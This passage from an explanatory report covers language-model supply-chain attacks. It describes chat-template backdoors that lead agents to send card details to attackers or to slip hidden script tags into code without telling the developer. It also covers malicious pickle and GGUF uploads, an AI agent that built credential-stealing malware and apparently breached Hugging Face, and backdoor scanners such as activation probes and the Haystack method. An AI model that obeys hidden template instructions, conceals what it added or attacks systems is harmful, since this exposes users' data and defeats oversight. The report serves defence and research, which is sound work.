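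browser-use lets a model operate a web browser. The researchers gave it Qwen3-14B with an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. Nobody had to type a trigger, because the template reacted to the fields of the payment form when they appeared in the agent's context. In all four triggered trials, the agent ran a short script that sent the buyer's name, addresses and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the payment page, it sent nothing. The card was fake and everything ran on the researchers' own machine.

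The template's file name suggests that the demonstration ran with the model's reasoning switched off. If so, it provides little evidence about whether reasoning would hinder this attack, as it seems to have hindered Qwen3-8B. The engine also loaded the template from a separate file instead of from inside the GGUF file. The model receives the same input either way, but the demonstration leaves out one step of the attack as the paper describes it.

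In the test of OpenHands, a programming agent, the trigger was an ordinary request that a developer might make towards the end of a project. In five triggered trials, the agent made the improvements the developer had asked for but also put a script tag in the web page, as BadSeek had done. It did not mention the tag in its explanation to the developer. In five trials without the trigger, it did not add the tag. When someone opened an affected page, the script stole data that included a login token for a remote code editor.

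With so few trials, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, and five out of five with a rate as low as 48%. The demonstrations show that the whole chain can work in real agent software, which the benchmarks couldn't show, but they add little to the estimate of how often it works.

They also come closer to remote code execution than BadSeek did. The shopping agent ran a script the attacker had written, without anyone having to save or open anything first. The script was confined to the browser, but it could read a payment form, which was enough for the attack. In the programming case, a thief who used the stolen token to log in to the editor could probably run commands on the machine hosting it. Fogel and colleagues did not carry out attacks of that kind.

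### When the template itself attacks the machine

An older flaw could let attackers run commands directly from the same part of the model file. NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail* describes the flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs run GGUF models. The library ran the file's chat template with the full version of Jinja, a templating language. Full Jinja gives a template access to Python objects, and a skilled attacker can use those to reach functions that run any command. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

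When the victim loads and uses the file, this flaw lets the attacker's commands run with the permissions of the program that loaded it. The attack doesn't need an agent or a model that follows the hidden instructions.

The solution was to run templates in a sandbox, meaning a restricted version of Jinja that blocks access to dangerous Python features, not a separate machine or container. Safety CLI's *PyPi* (2024), a record of the library's security fixes, lists 0.2.72 as the patched version.

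Two years later the same mistake appeared in SGLang, one of the four engines Fogel and colleagues had used. According to CERT/CC, a feature that ranks documents by relevance ran templates without a sandbox, so a single request to it could trigger a malicious template. CERT/CC recommended a sandboxed version of Jinja, but received neither a reply nor a patch from the maintainers before it published in April 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

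Sandboxing a chat template does not stop it from adding hidden instructions. To format a conversation, a template must be able to check what a message contains and add text to it, and an altered template uses only these operations. A sandbox that blocked them would also break legitimate templates. An operator who has fixed CVE-2024-34359 therefore still needs another defense against the attack Fogel and colleagues describe.

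### Does this happen "without running code"?

In the case of CVE-2024-34359, plainly not. The attacker supplies a program and the victim's computer runs it.

A chat template is a program, so an attacker who hides instructions in one adds code that the victim's inference engine executes on every request. BadSeek, by contrast, changes only the model's weights. In a sandbox, the template code can only process text and can't open files or contact servers. Any such action comes later, from an agent that trusts the model's output.

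A chat template is a program in a readable language, so a person can open an altered one and read the hidden instruction, which nobody can do with weights. Altering the template is probably the easiest way to poison a model, and also the easiest to detect if someone inspects the template.

### What the hub's scanners looked for

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, which scans every upload for malware, unsafe file formats and other known threats. Their screenshot of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, shows a completed scan and no warning. They then removed the files. Wang and colleagues report that the platform's checks missed their templates too.

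The scanners worked as designed. They look for code that harms the machine loading the file, and a line that adds a sentence to a prompt doesn't do that.

Fogel explained in July 2025 that a model's page on Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file, although a repository often holds a dozen files compressed to different sizes. A user who checked the template on the page could therefore see a harmless one and still download a file with an altered one.

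Pillar told Hugging Face about this in June 2025. A week later the company replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point for future versions. LM Studio, a program for running models at home, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. According to Fogel, though, LM Studio's own interface for finding models did not show the templates, which makes that answer less reasonable. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

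### Comparing a template with a known-good one

The obvious defence is to compare a downloaded file's template with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files and displays any lines that differ. An added condition followed by an instruction would be easy to spot.

They doubt that this can work on a large scale, because organisations often have good reasons to change templates, such as adding their own system prompt or safety rules, and the tool would flag every such change. This is a problem for a hub, which can't know why an uploader changed a template. It is less of a problem for the organisation that made the changes, which can review its own version once, keep it as the reference and reject anything that differs.

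Reviewing every template looks manageable even for a hub. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could review them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. After that, the hub could recognise approved templates automatically and review only new ones. Attackers could flood it with trivial variations, so it would need some way to group those or to start with the most downloaded files. This would still take much less work than inspecting 1.8 million sets of weights.

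If the original developer is malicious, the fact that a template matches the developer's copy is little evidence that it is safe, and the same is true of a valid signature. Differences between the two can be innocent, because developers correct mistakes in their templates and older copies stay in circulation.

Users can avoid much of this by ignoring the template in the file. Engines can load a template from elsewhere, as the browser-use demonstration did, so a user can use the original developer's template with someone else's compressed copy of the weights. This removes a template backdoor even if nobody has noticed it. The template has to fit the model, or the replies get worse, but engines often have a suitable one built in for simple chat models. Fogel considers models that use tools riskier, because they tend to need special templates, in which users expect to see unfamiliar code.

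Automatic inspection is less dependable. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add system text, especially text that mentions a web address or claims authority. They say such a scanner would have flagged both of their poisoned files, but they give no false-positive rate and accept that a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern.

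Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify altered templates. It recognised them in only 15 of 200 attempts, though it never flagged a clean one. Their hidden instruction was only about how to label certain sentences, which looks innocent out of context. An instruction to send card details to a stranger should be easier to spot, and a newer model would probably do better.

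Removing conditional statements from templates would end the problem, but features such as tool calls depend on them. Templates can also be used to improve safety. Fogel and colleagues wrote safety instructions into the templates of seven models and tested each model with 100 prompts designed to get around its safety training. The average refusal rate rose from 61% to 69%, and to 73% when they added a safety-oriented system prompt. These instructions help against hostile users but don't protect against a template that an attacker has altered.

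Defences against prompt injection don't help much either. Fogel and colleagues tried four that came with the two benchmarks, and most barely changed the results. Such defences typically mark outside content as untrusted or remind the agent of its task, but the hidden instruction sits with the system prompt, where the agent normally gets its instructions. One defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on ASB from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task. None of these experiments included checking the tool calls themselves, as Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor does. That should also work against altered templates.

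An operator can also record the finished prompt, after the template has run and before the model receives it. Security products usually watch the traffic between the application and the engine, where the hidden instruction doesn't exist yet, but the finished prompt contains it in full. The engine could compare that prompt with the original messages and hold back any request with added text that the operator hasn't approved. Approved text might include the markers, the date and a standard greeting. This check would work even if nobody had guessed the trigger, because the template adds the instruction to the prompt when the trigger appears.

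## Malicious model files found on public hubs

For years, attackers have uploaded files containing code that harms the machine loading them, so Hugging Face's scanners look for such code. In most of the cases that researchers have published, the attacker puts an ordinary malicious program in or beside the weights, and it starts when someone loads the model or runs a script that came with it, whatever the model writes. Uploads that rely on the model's output are rarer, and the most detailed reports of them date from November 2026.

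### Weights stored as instructions

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can store a trained model's weights as a list of steps for rebuilding them. Some steps make Python call a named function, which a harmless file uses for jobs such as creating an empty table of the right size. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands, and Python calls it while loading the file. The attack runs before the model generates any text, so it works even if the weights are useless or missing.

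HITB (2024), reposting an Ars Technica article, reports that the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded. One gave an outsider remote control of the machine. Most looked like harmless proofs of concept, and JFrog called only ten "truly malicious". Security researchers may also have made some of the more alarming ones. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that a model called goober2 and many others apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network.

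There is similar doubt about two malicious pickle models reported in 2025. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged either, but according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the one researchers examined looked like a test of the technique.

ReversingLabs, a security company that analysed those two models, explains why the scanners are limited. Picklescan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, compares the functions named in a file with a list of dangerous ones. Another company, Checkmarx, found functions missing from the list that could also run code. Picklescan also couldn't properly read damaged pickle files. Blocklists usually have these problems, which also let attackers past the filters in Langroid and Semantic Kernel.

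Developers build most open-weight models in PyTorch. Since version 2.6, the library has by default accepted only the steps needed to rebuild weights when loading a model file.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run. It begins with a description of each block of weights (its name, dimensions and type of number), followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Unless the loader has a bug, loading the file cannot run a program.

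The protection safetensors offers covers only the weights file. The same repository can also hold malicious Python code, an altered chat template or a harmful script that users run when they follow the instructions. The format also doesn't restrict how the model behaves once it is running, so it can store a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

Converting old pickle files to safetensors has its own risk, because the conversion software must first open the pickle file. HiddenLayer, a security company, built a malicious model that let its researchers impersonate the bot Hugging Face used for these conversions. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* explains that an attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models in the bot's name. The weakness was in the conversion service, not the safetensors format.

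### Python code beside the weights

Python code bundled with a model is meant to be run, so no trick is needed to execute it. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that contain the kind of code a loader may execute.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
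| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Together the hubs hold 46,097 repositories with custom code, although some of the code is probably duplicated because OpenCSG copies repositories from other hubs. The share of Hugging Face repositories with custom code is small, but this figure gives little-used and popular models the same weight. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek R1 as an example of a model that people load with the trust setting switched on. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

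The trust setting is the main barrier, but not everyone knows what it does. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions and found many people who thought it only let the loader read a model's metadata. Someone who believes this has no reason to hesitate before turning it on.

Model hubs differ in how much they protect users. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed five hubs in October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning of every upload. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand, and the other three hubs documented no scanning. None of the five isolated custom code while it ran.

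Even on Hugging Face, a clean scan is weak evidence that bundled Python is safe. Siddiq and colleagues scanned the repositories they had collected with four tools of the kind Hugging Face uses, and found nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded. They attribute this to the tools being designed mainly to examine weight files.

A broader search for malware signatures flagged 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 7%, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D drawings. Many of the others were for code that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, which both malware and legitimate software sometimes do. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of embedded malware in these matches. Their study measures how many models could run a stranger's code, but provides very little evidence of how many are malicious.

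In 2026, developers fixed flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let a repository's code run even when the user had left the trust setting off. CVE-2026-4372 affected Transformers, the standard loader for language models, until version 5.3.0. Diffusers, a library for image-generation models, had three such flaws until version 0.38.0. Users therefore need a current version of the library as well as the right setting, and servers should load unfamiliar models in an isolated environment in case another such flaw is found.

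Datasets can also carry code, and Hugging Face, which specialises in hosting such files, was breached this way in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines through a bundled loading script and a template in the dataset's settings. The intruder then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through internal systems. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face blocked both routes and said it had found no sign of tampering with public models. No language model's weights played any part in the break-in.

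### Repositories that only pretend to offer a model

Some attackers rely on users to run the malicious code, rather than having it run when a model is loaded. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a Python script that downloaded a program that stole data from Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* adds that the instructions told users to start the script themselves. The stolen data included browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

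The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks somebody almost certainly inflated these numbers. Nobody knows how many people ran the script, but the case shows that download counts are a poor sign of safety, because an attacker can easily raise a count that nobody can check. The Hacker News (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script. Several used the names of popular models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

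In other cases, attackers use the hub as little more than free storage. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that researchers at the security company Bitdefender found criminals keeping a malicious Android app on Hugging Face. The victims were phone users who had installed a fake antivirus program. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) describes a larger campaign, in which JFrog counted 3,501 pages that led players of the game Roblox to a data-stealing program. The attackers also set up at least 201 model repositories, some empty.

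The number of malicious uploads to Hugging Face is a poor measure of the danger from poisoned models, because the 3,501 Roblox pages did not need a model and far outnumber the other uploads described here.

### Fake models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned copy of a small Llama model. The files contained a credential-stealing program and no real weights. JFrog described the case in a post, "The Agent That Robbed Itself", which is the basis for the detailed account in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

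The attacker had prepared three ways for the program to start:

- Bundled Python code would run it if the user had switched on the trust setting.
- Two pickle files would run it while the loader unpacked them.
- The chat template tried to break out of the restricted environment in which loaders run templates.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked the pickle files by default, and Transformers' template sandbox blocks the third route. Users with current software who left the trust setting off should therefore have been safe from all three. The danger was greater on servers that run templates without a sandbox.

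The program gathered passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A simple list of approved addresses does not stop this upload, because a server that downloads models has to be able to reach Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after publication, the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to the internet, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent, called ARTEX, is designed for attacks and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

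Five hours later, the same account returned under another name with a fake Mistral model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The program in it searched for settings typical of one kind of model-hosting service. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. Nine were tests, two were for storing stolen data, and two were the fake models. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

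In this case, the attacker used an AI agent to write the malware, and the models offered for download could not function as language models. A person with the same skills could have written the same malware, but the agent may make it faster to try again, since it produced a second version within hours of the first.

### Five GGUF files that used the model's replies

Two days after the fake Llama appeared, a different attacker used working models. On 14 and 16 November, an account called Mir2k had uploaded two GGUF models, both advertised as free of the usual restrictions on what a model will say. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026), summarizing a report by the Japanese site GIGAZINE, says that both files contained a Windows trojan (malware disguised as something useful) from the start. The trojan was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that programs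 for running models don't read, so the models worked normally and nothing started the trojan.

On 26 November, the account replaced the chat templates with ones instructing the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract the trojan from the model's own file and run it. According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the command looked like a technical fix, and the attacker hoped users would paste it into a terminal.

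*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. It also says that chatting with the model does not infect the computer and that the user has to run the command. Head Topics implies that loading the new template was enough, but iXBT's version is more plausible because a template in a sandbox can only produce text. JFrog knows of only one flaw through which loading a GGUF file has run code, in old versions of llama-cpp-python, although CERT/CC's advisory on SGLang describes a similar weakness.

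A second account, timdedid, targeted agents with three programming models whose files contained no trojan. When the user's message contained certain words, the altered template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. An agent with terminal access could do this without anyone pasting a command. Nobody has established what the script contained.

Fogel and colleagues had tested this attack in the laboratory, and someone has now apparently tried it on the public. If an agent followed the instruction, the result would be full remote code execution. But the accounts give no sign that any agent did, and they don't report how often the models followed it. 黃 says the attack needed no confirmation from the user, but also advises readers to switch off automatic execution. An agent that asks before running a command would therefore presumably still have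 shown it to the user.

Both accounts' attacks relied on something outside the model file. Mir2k's file included both the instruction and the trojan, which made the first stage unusually close to an offline attack, but a person had to carry out the command. The timdedid attack didn't need a person to do this, but the agent had to fetch the script from the internet, so blocking unapproved addresses would probably have stopped it.

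All this rests on a single investigation. A researcher named Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories for the security project Malspark and reported the five models, and the press accounts repeat his findings. 黃 reports that Hugging Face removed all five repositories. The removal lends the central claim some support but doesn't confirm details such as what the trojan could do.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later, but these figures don't show how many people were infected. The templates in Mir2k's two models changed only on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded either one before then got a dormant trojan and a model that never mentioned it. At least 379 downloads of the five models came after the change. Download counts can also include downloads by automated tools, such as scanners.

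### What a hub-wide scan can count

Malspark's scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. *Canary*, a scan whose creator is not named, claims a much higher rate, with 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700, and no false positives. The Next Web (2026) cites a far larger number from a scan by the security company Protect AI, which found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

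These results are consistent because each scan counted something different. Malspark's denominator covers all public repositories, most of which contain no GGUF file, while Canary's covers only GGUF models. Canary also looked for templates that change a model's output for any purpose, including those that don't lead anyone to malware. Protect AI's total includes files that merely could run code, and it averages nearly seven issues per model. The Next Web also reports that JFrog's tools removed 96% of false alarms on Hugging Face, so many earlier warnings must have been about harmless files.

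Scanners can do some of this work without running the model or even downloading all of it. A GGUF file begins with a list of its blocks of weights, including where each one starts and how large it is. From this a scanner can work out where the file should end:

unexplained data = actual file size − expected file size

A few bytes of padding at the end of a file are normal, but Mir2k's trojan took up more than 11 megabytes. The template is readable text near the beginning. Malspark has released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that checks both ends of a file remotely and can make a copy without the added data. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* inspects templates in a similar way on a large scale, on the grounds that most people who run models can't see what instructions the models receive.

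None of these methods can say anything about a backdoor in the weights. If a scan examines N models, a share q of them are malicious in some particular way, and the scanner recognises such a model with probability s, then

expected number found = N × q × s

For a program attached to the end of a GGUF file, s may be close to 1, and a low count is good evidence that such files are rare. For a backdoor in the weights, s is 0 because these scanners don't examine how the weights make the model behave, so the expected count is zero however many such models the hub contains. The safetensors format doesn't help a scanner find the backdoor. A poisoned agent like SilentCall's would have a normal template, no bundled program and a file of the expected size.

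### Weight backdoors outside the laboratory

No public report up to December 2026 appears to confirm that backdoored weights have caused a machine outside a laboratory to run an attacker's commands. The known examples, such as BadSeek and SilentCall, come from researchers.

One explanation is that attackers have little reason to train a backdoor into a model's weights. The fake Privacy Filter needed a copied description and a script, and Mir2k's attack needed a changed template and a program added to a file. Neither required training, and a backdoor in the weights would have gotten the attacker the same passwords. Such a backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months or whose target checks downloads carefully.

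The other explanation is that victims wouldn't recognise such an attack. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has uploaded the company's access keys. The logs show the command but not whether it came from a web page the agent had read, a template or the weights. To trace it to the weights, an investigator would need the exact model file and the full conversation, and would have to reproduce the behaviour with all other causes ruled out. Many companies would replace the keys and delete the agent without investigating further.

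Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the published cases how much each contributes. Attackers have already put working malware on public hubs, both as code that runs on loading and as scripts that users start themselves. Defences against these two methods take little effort, so they should come first. An organisation that gives an agent valuable credentials has more reason to go beyond them.

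### What a signature proves

Several of these attacks depended on users not knowing who had made a file, or not noticing that it had changed. Digital signatures address this. The publisher runs the files through a hash function, which reduces them to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key:

- the publisher computes signature = Sign(secret key, H(files))
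- the user accepts the download if Verify(public key, H(downloaded files), signature) succeeds

Changing a single character in the files changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. If the check succeeds, the user knows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly these files. The check doesn't examine what the files do, so it works the same way for a safe model and a poisoned one.

Checking a signature helps only users who already have a reason to trust the signer. A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter, because its publisher didn't have OpenAI's key. But Mir2k could have signed both of its models in its own name, before and after it changed the templates, and every check would have succeeded.

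The signature must also cover everything that affects the model. If a publisher signs only the weight files, an attacker can change the template or Python code stored beside them without invalidating the signature. A GGUF file is simpler to sign because one fingerprint covers the weights, the template and anything added at the end.

Hugging Face's verified badges provide less assurance than a signature. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a badge confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models. The badge is also tied to the account, so anyone who hijacks the account can publish under it. The hijacker couldn't sign models with a key that the organisation keeps elsewhere, but this protects users only if they check signatures instead of relying on the badge.

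Users can protect themselves against later changes by pinning, which means telling the loader to fetch a specific version of a repository rather than the newest. A user who had pinned Mir2k's first version would not have received the new template on 26 November. They would still have had the trojan on their disk, so pinning is useful mainly after a person or a scanner has inspected the pinned version. ThreatRoundup recommends also reading any Python files. According to Siddiq and colleagues, developers often confuse pinning with the trust setting and believe that handling one also handles the other.

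Compressed copies are harder to verify. Compression changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and the volunteer who made the copy can only sign as themselves. A user who doesn't know the volunteer can avoid having to trust them by downloading the signed original and compressing it on their own machine, though this takes more storage and time.

A provenance record contains more than a signature on the finished file. It documents how the model was made, including the model it started from, the training data, the training code and who ran that code. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned examples, a developer with such records can find every model trained on it. Siddiq and colleagues want hubs to make integrity and provenance checks mandatory.

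A malicious publisher can sign a false training record, so a record is more convincing when someone else produces it, such as a hub that runs the training itself and logs which data it used. Such a record would also make Pallakonda and colleagues' weight audit more practical. But even an accurate record may list a dataset whose poisoned examples nobody has noticed, and a model trained on that dataset will still have the backdoor.

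## Scanning a model for backdoors before use

Malware scanners on public hubs don't check how a model behaves, so a user who is worried about the weights has to test them some other way. The obvious way is to send the model many prompts and read the replies. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. The probability that 10,000 random prompts all lack it is

0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so about nine testers in ten would see nothing unusual. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and would then have to spot the bad reply among all the others. A service with a million requests a day would meet the same trigger about ten times daily.

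Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe the same problem for a bank that buys a loan-approval program. The bank can check the program's accuracy on past applications, but a program that is accurate on those can still behave in any way on an application that hardly ever occurs.

Guessing the trigger is even less promising. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token phrases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about a million years. Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model.

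### Sleeper agents and activation probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied models they had deliberately backdoored. Some wrote secure code when the prompt set the current year as one year and insecure code when it set it as the next. Others answered every question with an insult once the trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

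A follow-up, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, examined the models' internal activity. The researchers ran two short texts through a model. Each asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the hidden state at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction v, and the probe scores any prompt x by how far its hidden state h(x) lies along that direction:

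- v = h("no") − h("yes")
- score(x) = v · h(x)

Neither text contained the trigger or any code. Even so, in 99.3% of random pairings, the probe gave a prompt that activates the backdoor a higher score than one that doesn't. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in the same base model without a backdoor. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions that contained the trigger year, so its score seems to depend on what the model is about to do, not just on the date.

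The signal was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure. Anthropic suggests that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

A probe of this kind also can't search for a trigger, because it only scores the prompts it receives. A user who tests a model with 10,000 prompts that all lack the trigger learns nothing from the probe. It is more useful as a monitor that checks each prompt while the model is in service. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting misbehaviour as it happens as separate problems.

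*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Components of the hidden state separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but disabling such a component didn't always prevent the switch.

### How the Haystack scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the search problem with a scanner that needs only the model's files. Unlike the weight comparison for BadSeek, it doesn't require a clean copy of the model. The user also doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or payload. The scanner runs the model many times but never trains it.

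It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduce their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones, probably because so many of the poisoned examples repeat the same words. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's first message would begin, and lets the model continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
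2. It searches the resulting texts for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA, and keeps the largest group of similar strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's processing changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It places each of the ten before further prompts. If at least one candidate changes the replies drastically, the scanner reports a backdoor and names the candidate.

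The first two steps make the search manageable by replacing 10²² possible phrases with a short list. The third step combines three signals, one of which comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Tokens in a prompt normally draw on whatever comes before them, but in a backdoored model the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.

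Another signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If a model considers eight tokens equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if it is certain of one token, the entropy is 0. A prompt such as "Write a poem about joy" has many possible continuations. A trigger that always leads to the same reply leaves only one, so the entropy collapses. The last signal is how unlikely the model's usual reply has become. For a candidate x, the scanner adds up

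L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·B(x)

where A is the attention that the prompt gives to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output (with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself), and B is the scaled log-probability of the usual reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each signal. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to approximate versions of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to any three of the five, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and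 that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

### What the test results support

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Most gave a fixed insult when the trigger appeared, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt named a certain year.

| Model | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
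|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its replies unusually similar. The paper reports false positives only for the fixed-reply test, so it is unclear how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean model.

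All 41 models in the first column had the same trigger and payload, but they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, but it is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors the scanner can find. Half of the examples used to poison these models contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. An attacker who poisons somebody else's data would usually control a far smaller share of it.

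The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply backdoors. In two cases, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected a fragment of the insult instead of the trigger. Anyone who read the list of candidates would have noticed the insult, so a manual check might catch some backdoors that the automatic verdict misses.

The claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the payload needs some qualification, because the scanner was set up differently for each payload. To find the fixed reply, it measured whether answers to different questions became alike. To find insecure code, it used coding prompts, gave the attention signal more weight and had CodeQL count the flaws. Someone with an unfamiliar model doesn't know which version to run, and neither version looks for unwanted tool calls. SilentCall's poisoned agents, with one trigger year and one fixed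 command, seem a promising target, but nobody has reported scanning them this way. The defender would need to compare tool calls with and without each candidate trigger, and should start the leak at the system prompt, where SilentCall's trigger appears.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner detected backdoors better than two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan found none of the fixed-reply backdoors unless it was given the payload. BAIT scored 92.3% on the Phi-4-mini models and 76.9% on the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83.3% for the new scanner. But BAIT's percentages match 12 and 10 out of 13 models, and the paper lists only 12 of each, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

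One of the researchers' failed attempts also shows that a crude backdoor can be visible without its trigger. They first copied the original *Sleeper Agents* set-up, with one year for secure code and another for insecure code. When a prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote flawed code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. Anyone who ran a security checker on ordinary output from these models would have had reason to reject them, even without suspecting a backdoor.

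The paper mainly covers fixed triggers learned through supervised fine-tuning. Triggers that depend on context are largely untested, and an attacker might train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers. Microsoft's research announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and that it can miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. The scanner can't check models that users reach only through a company's servers. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

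### Other ways to search

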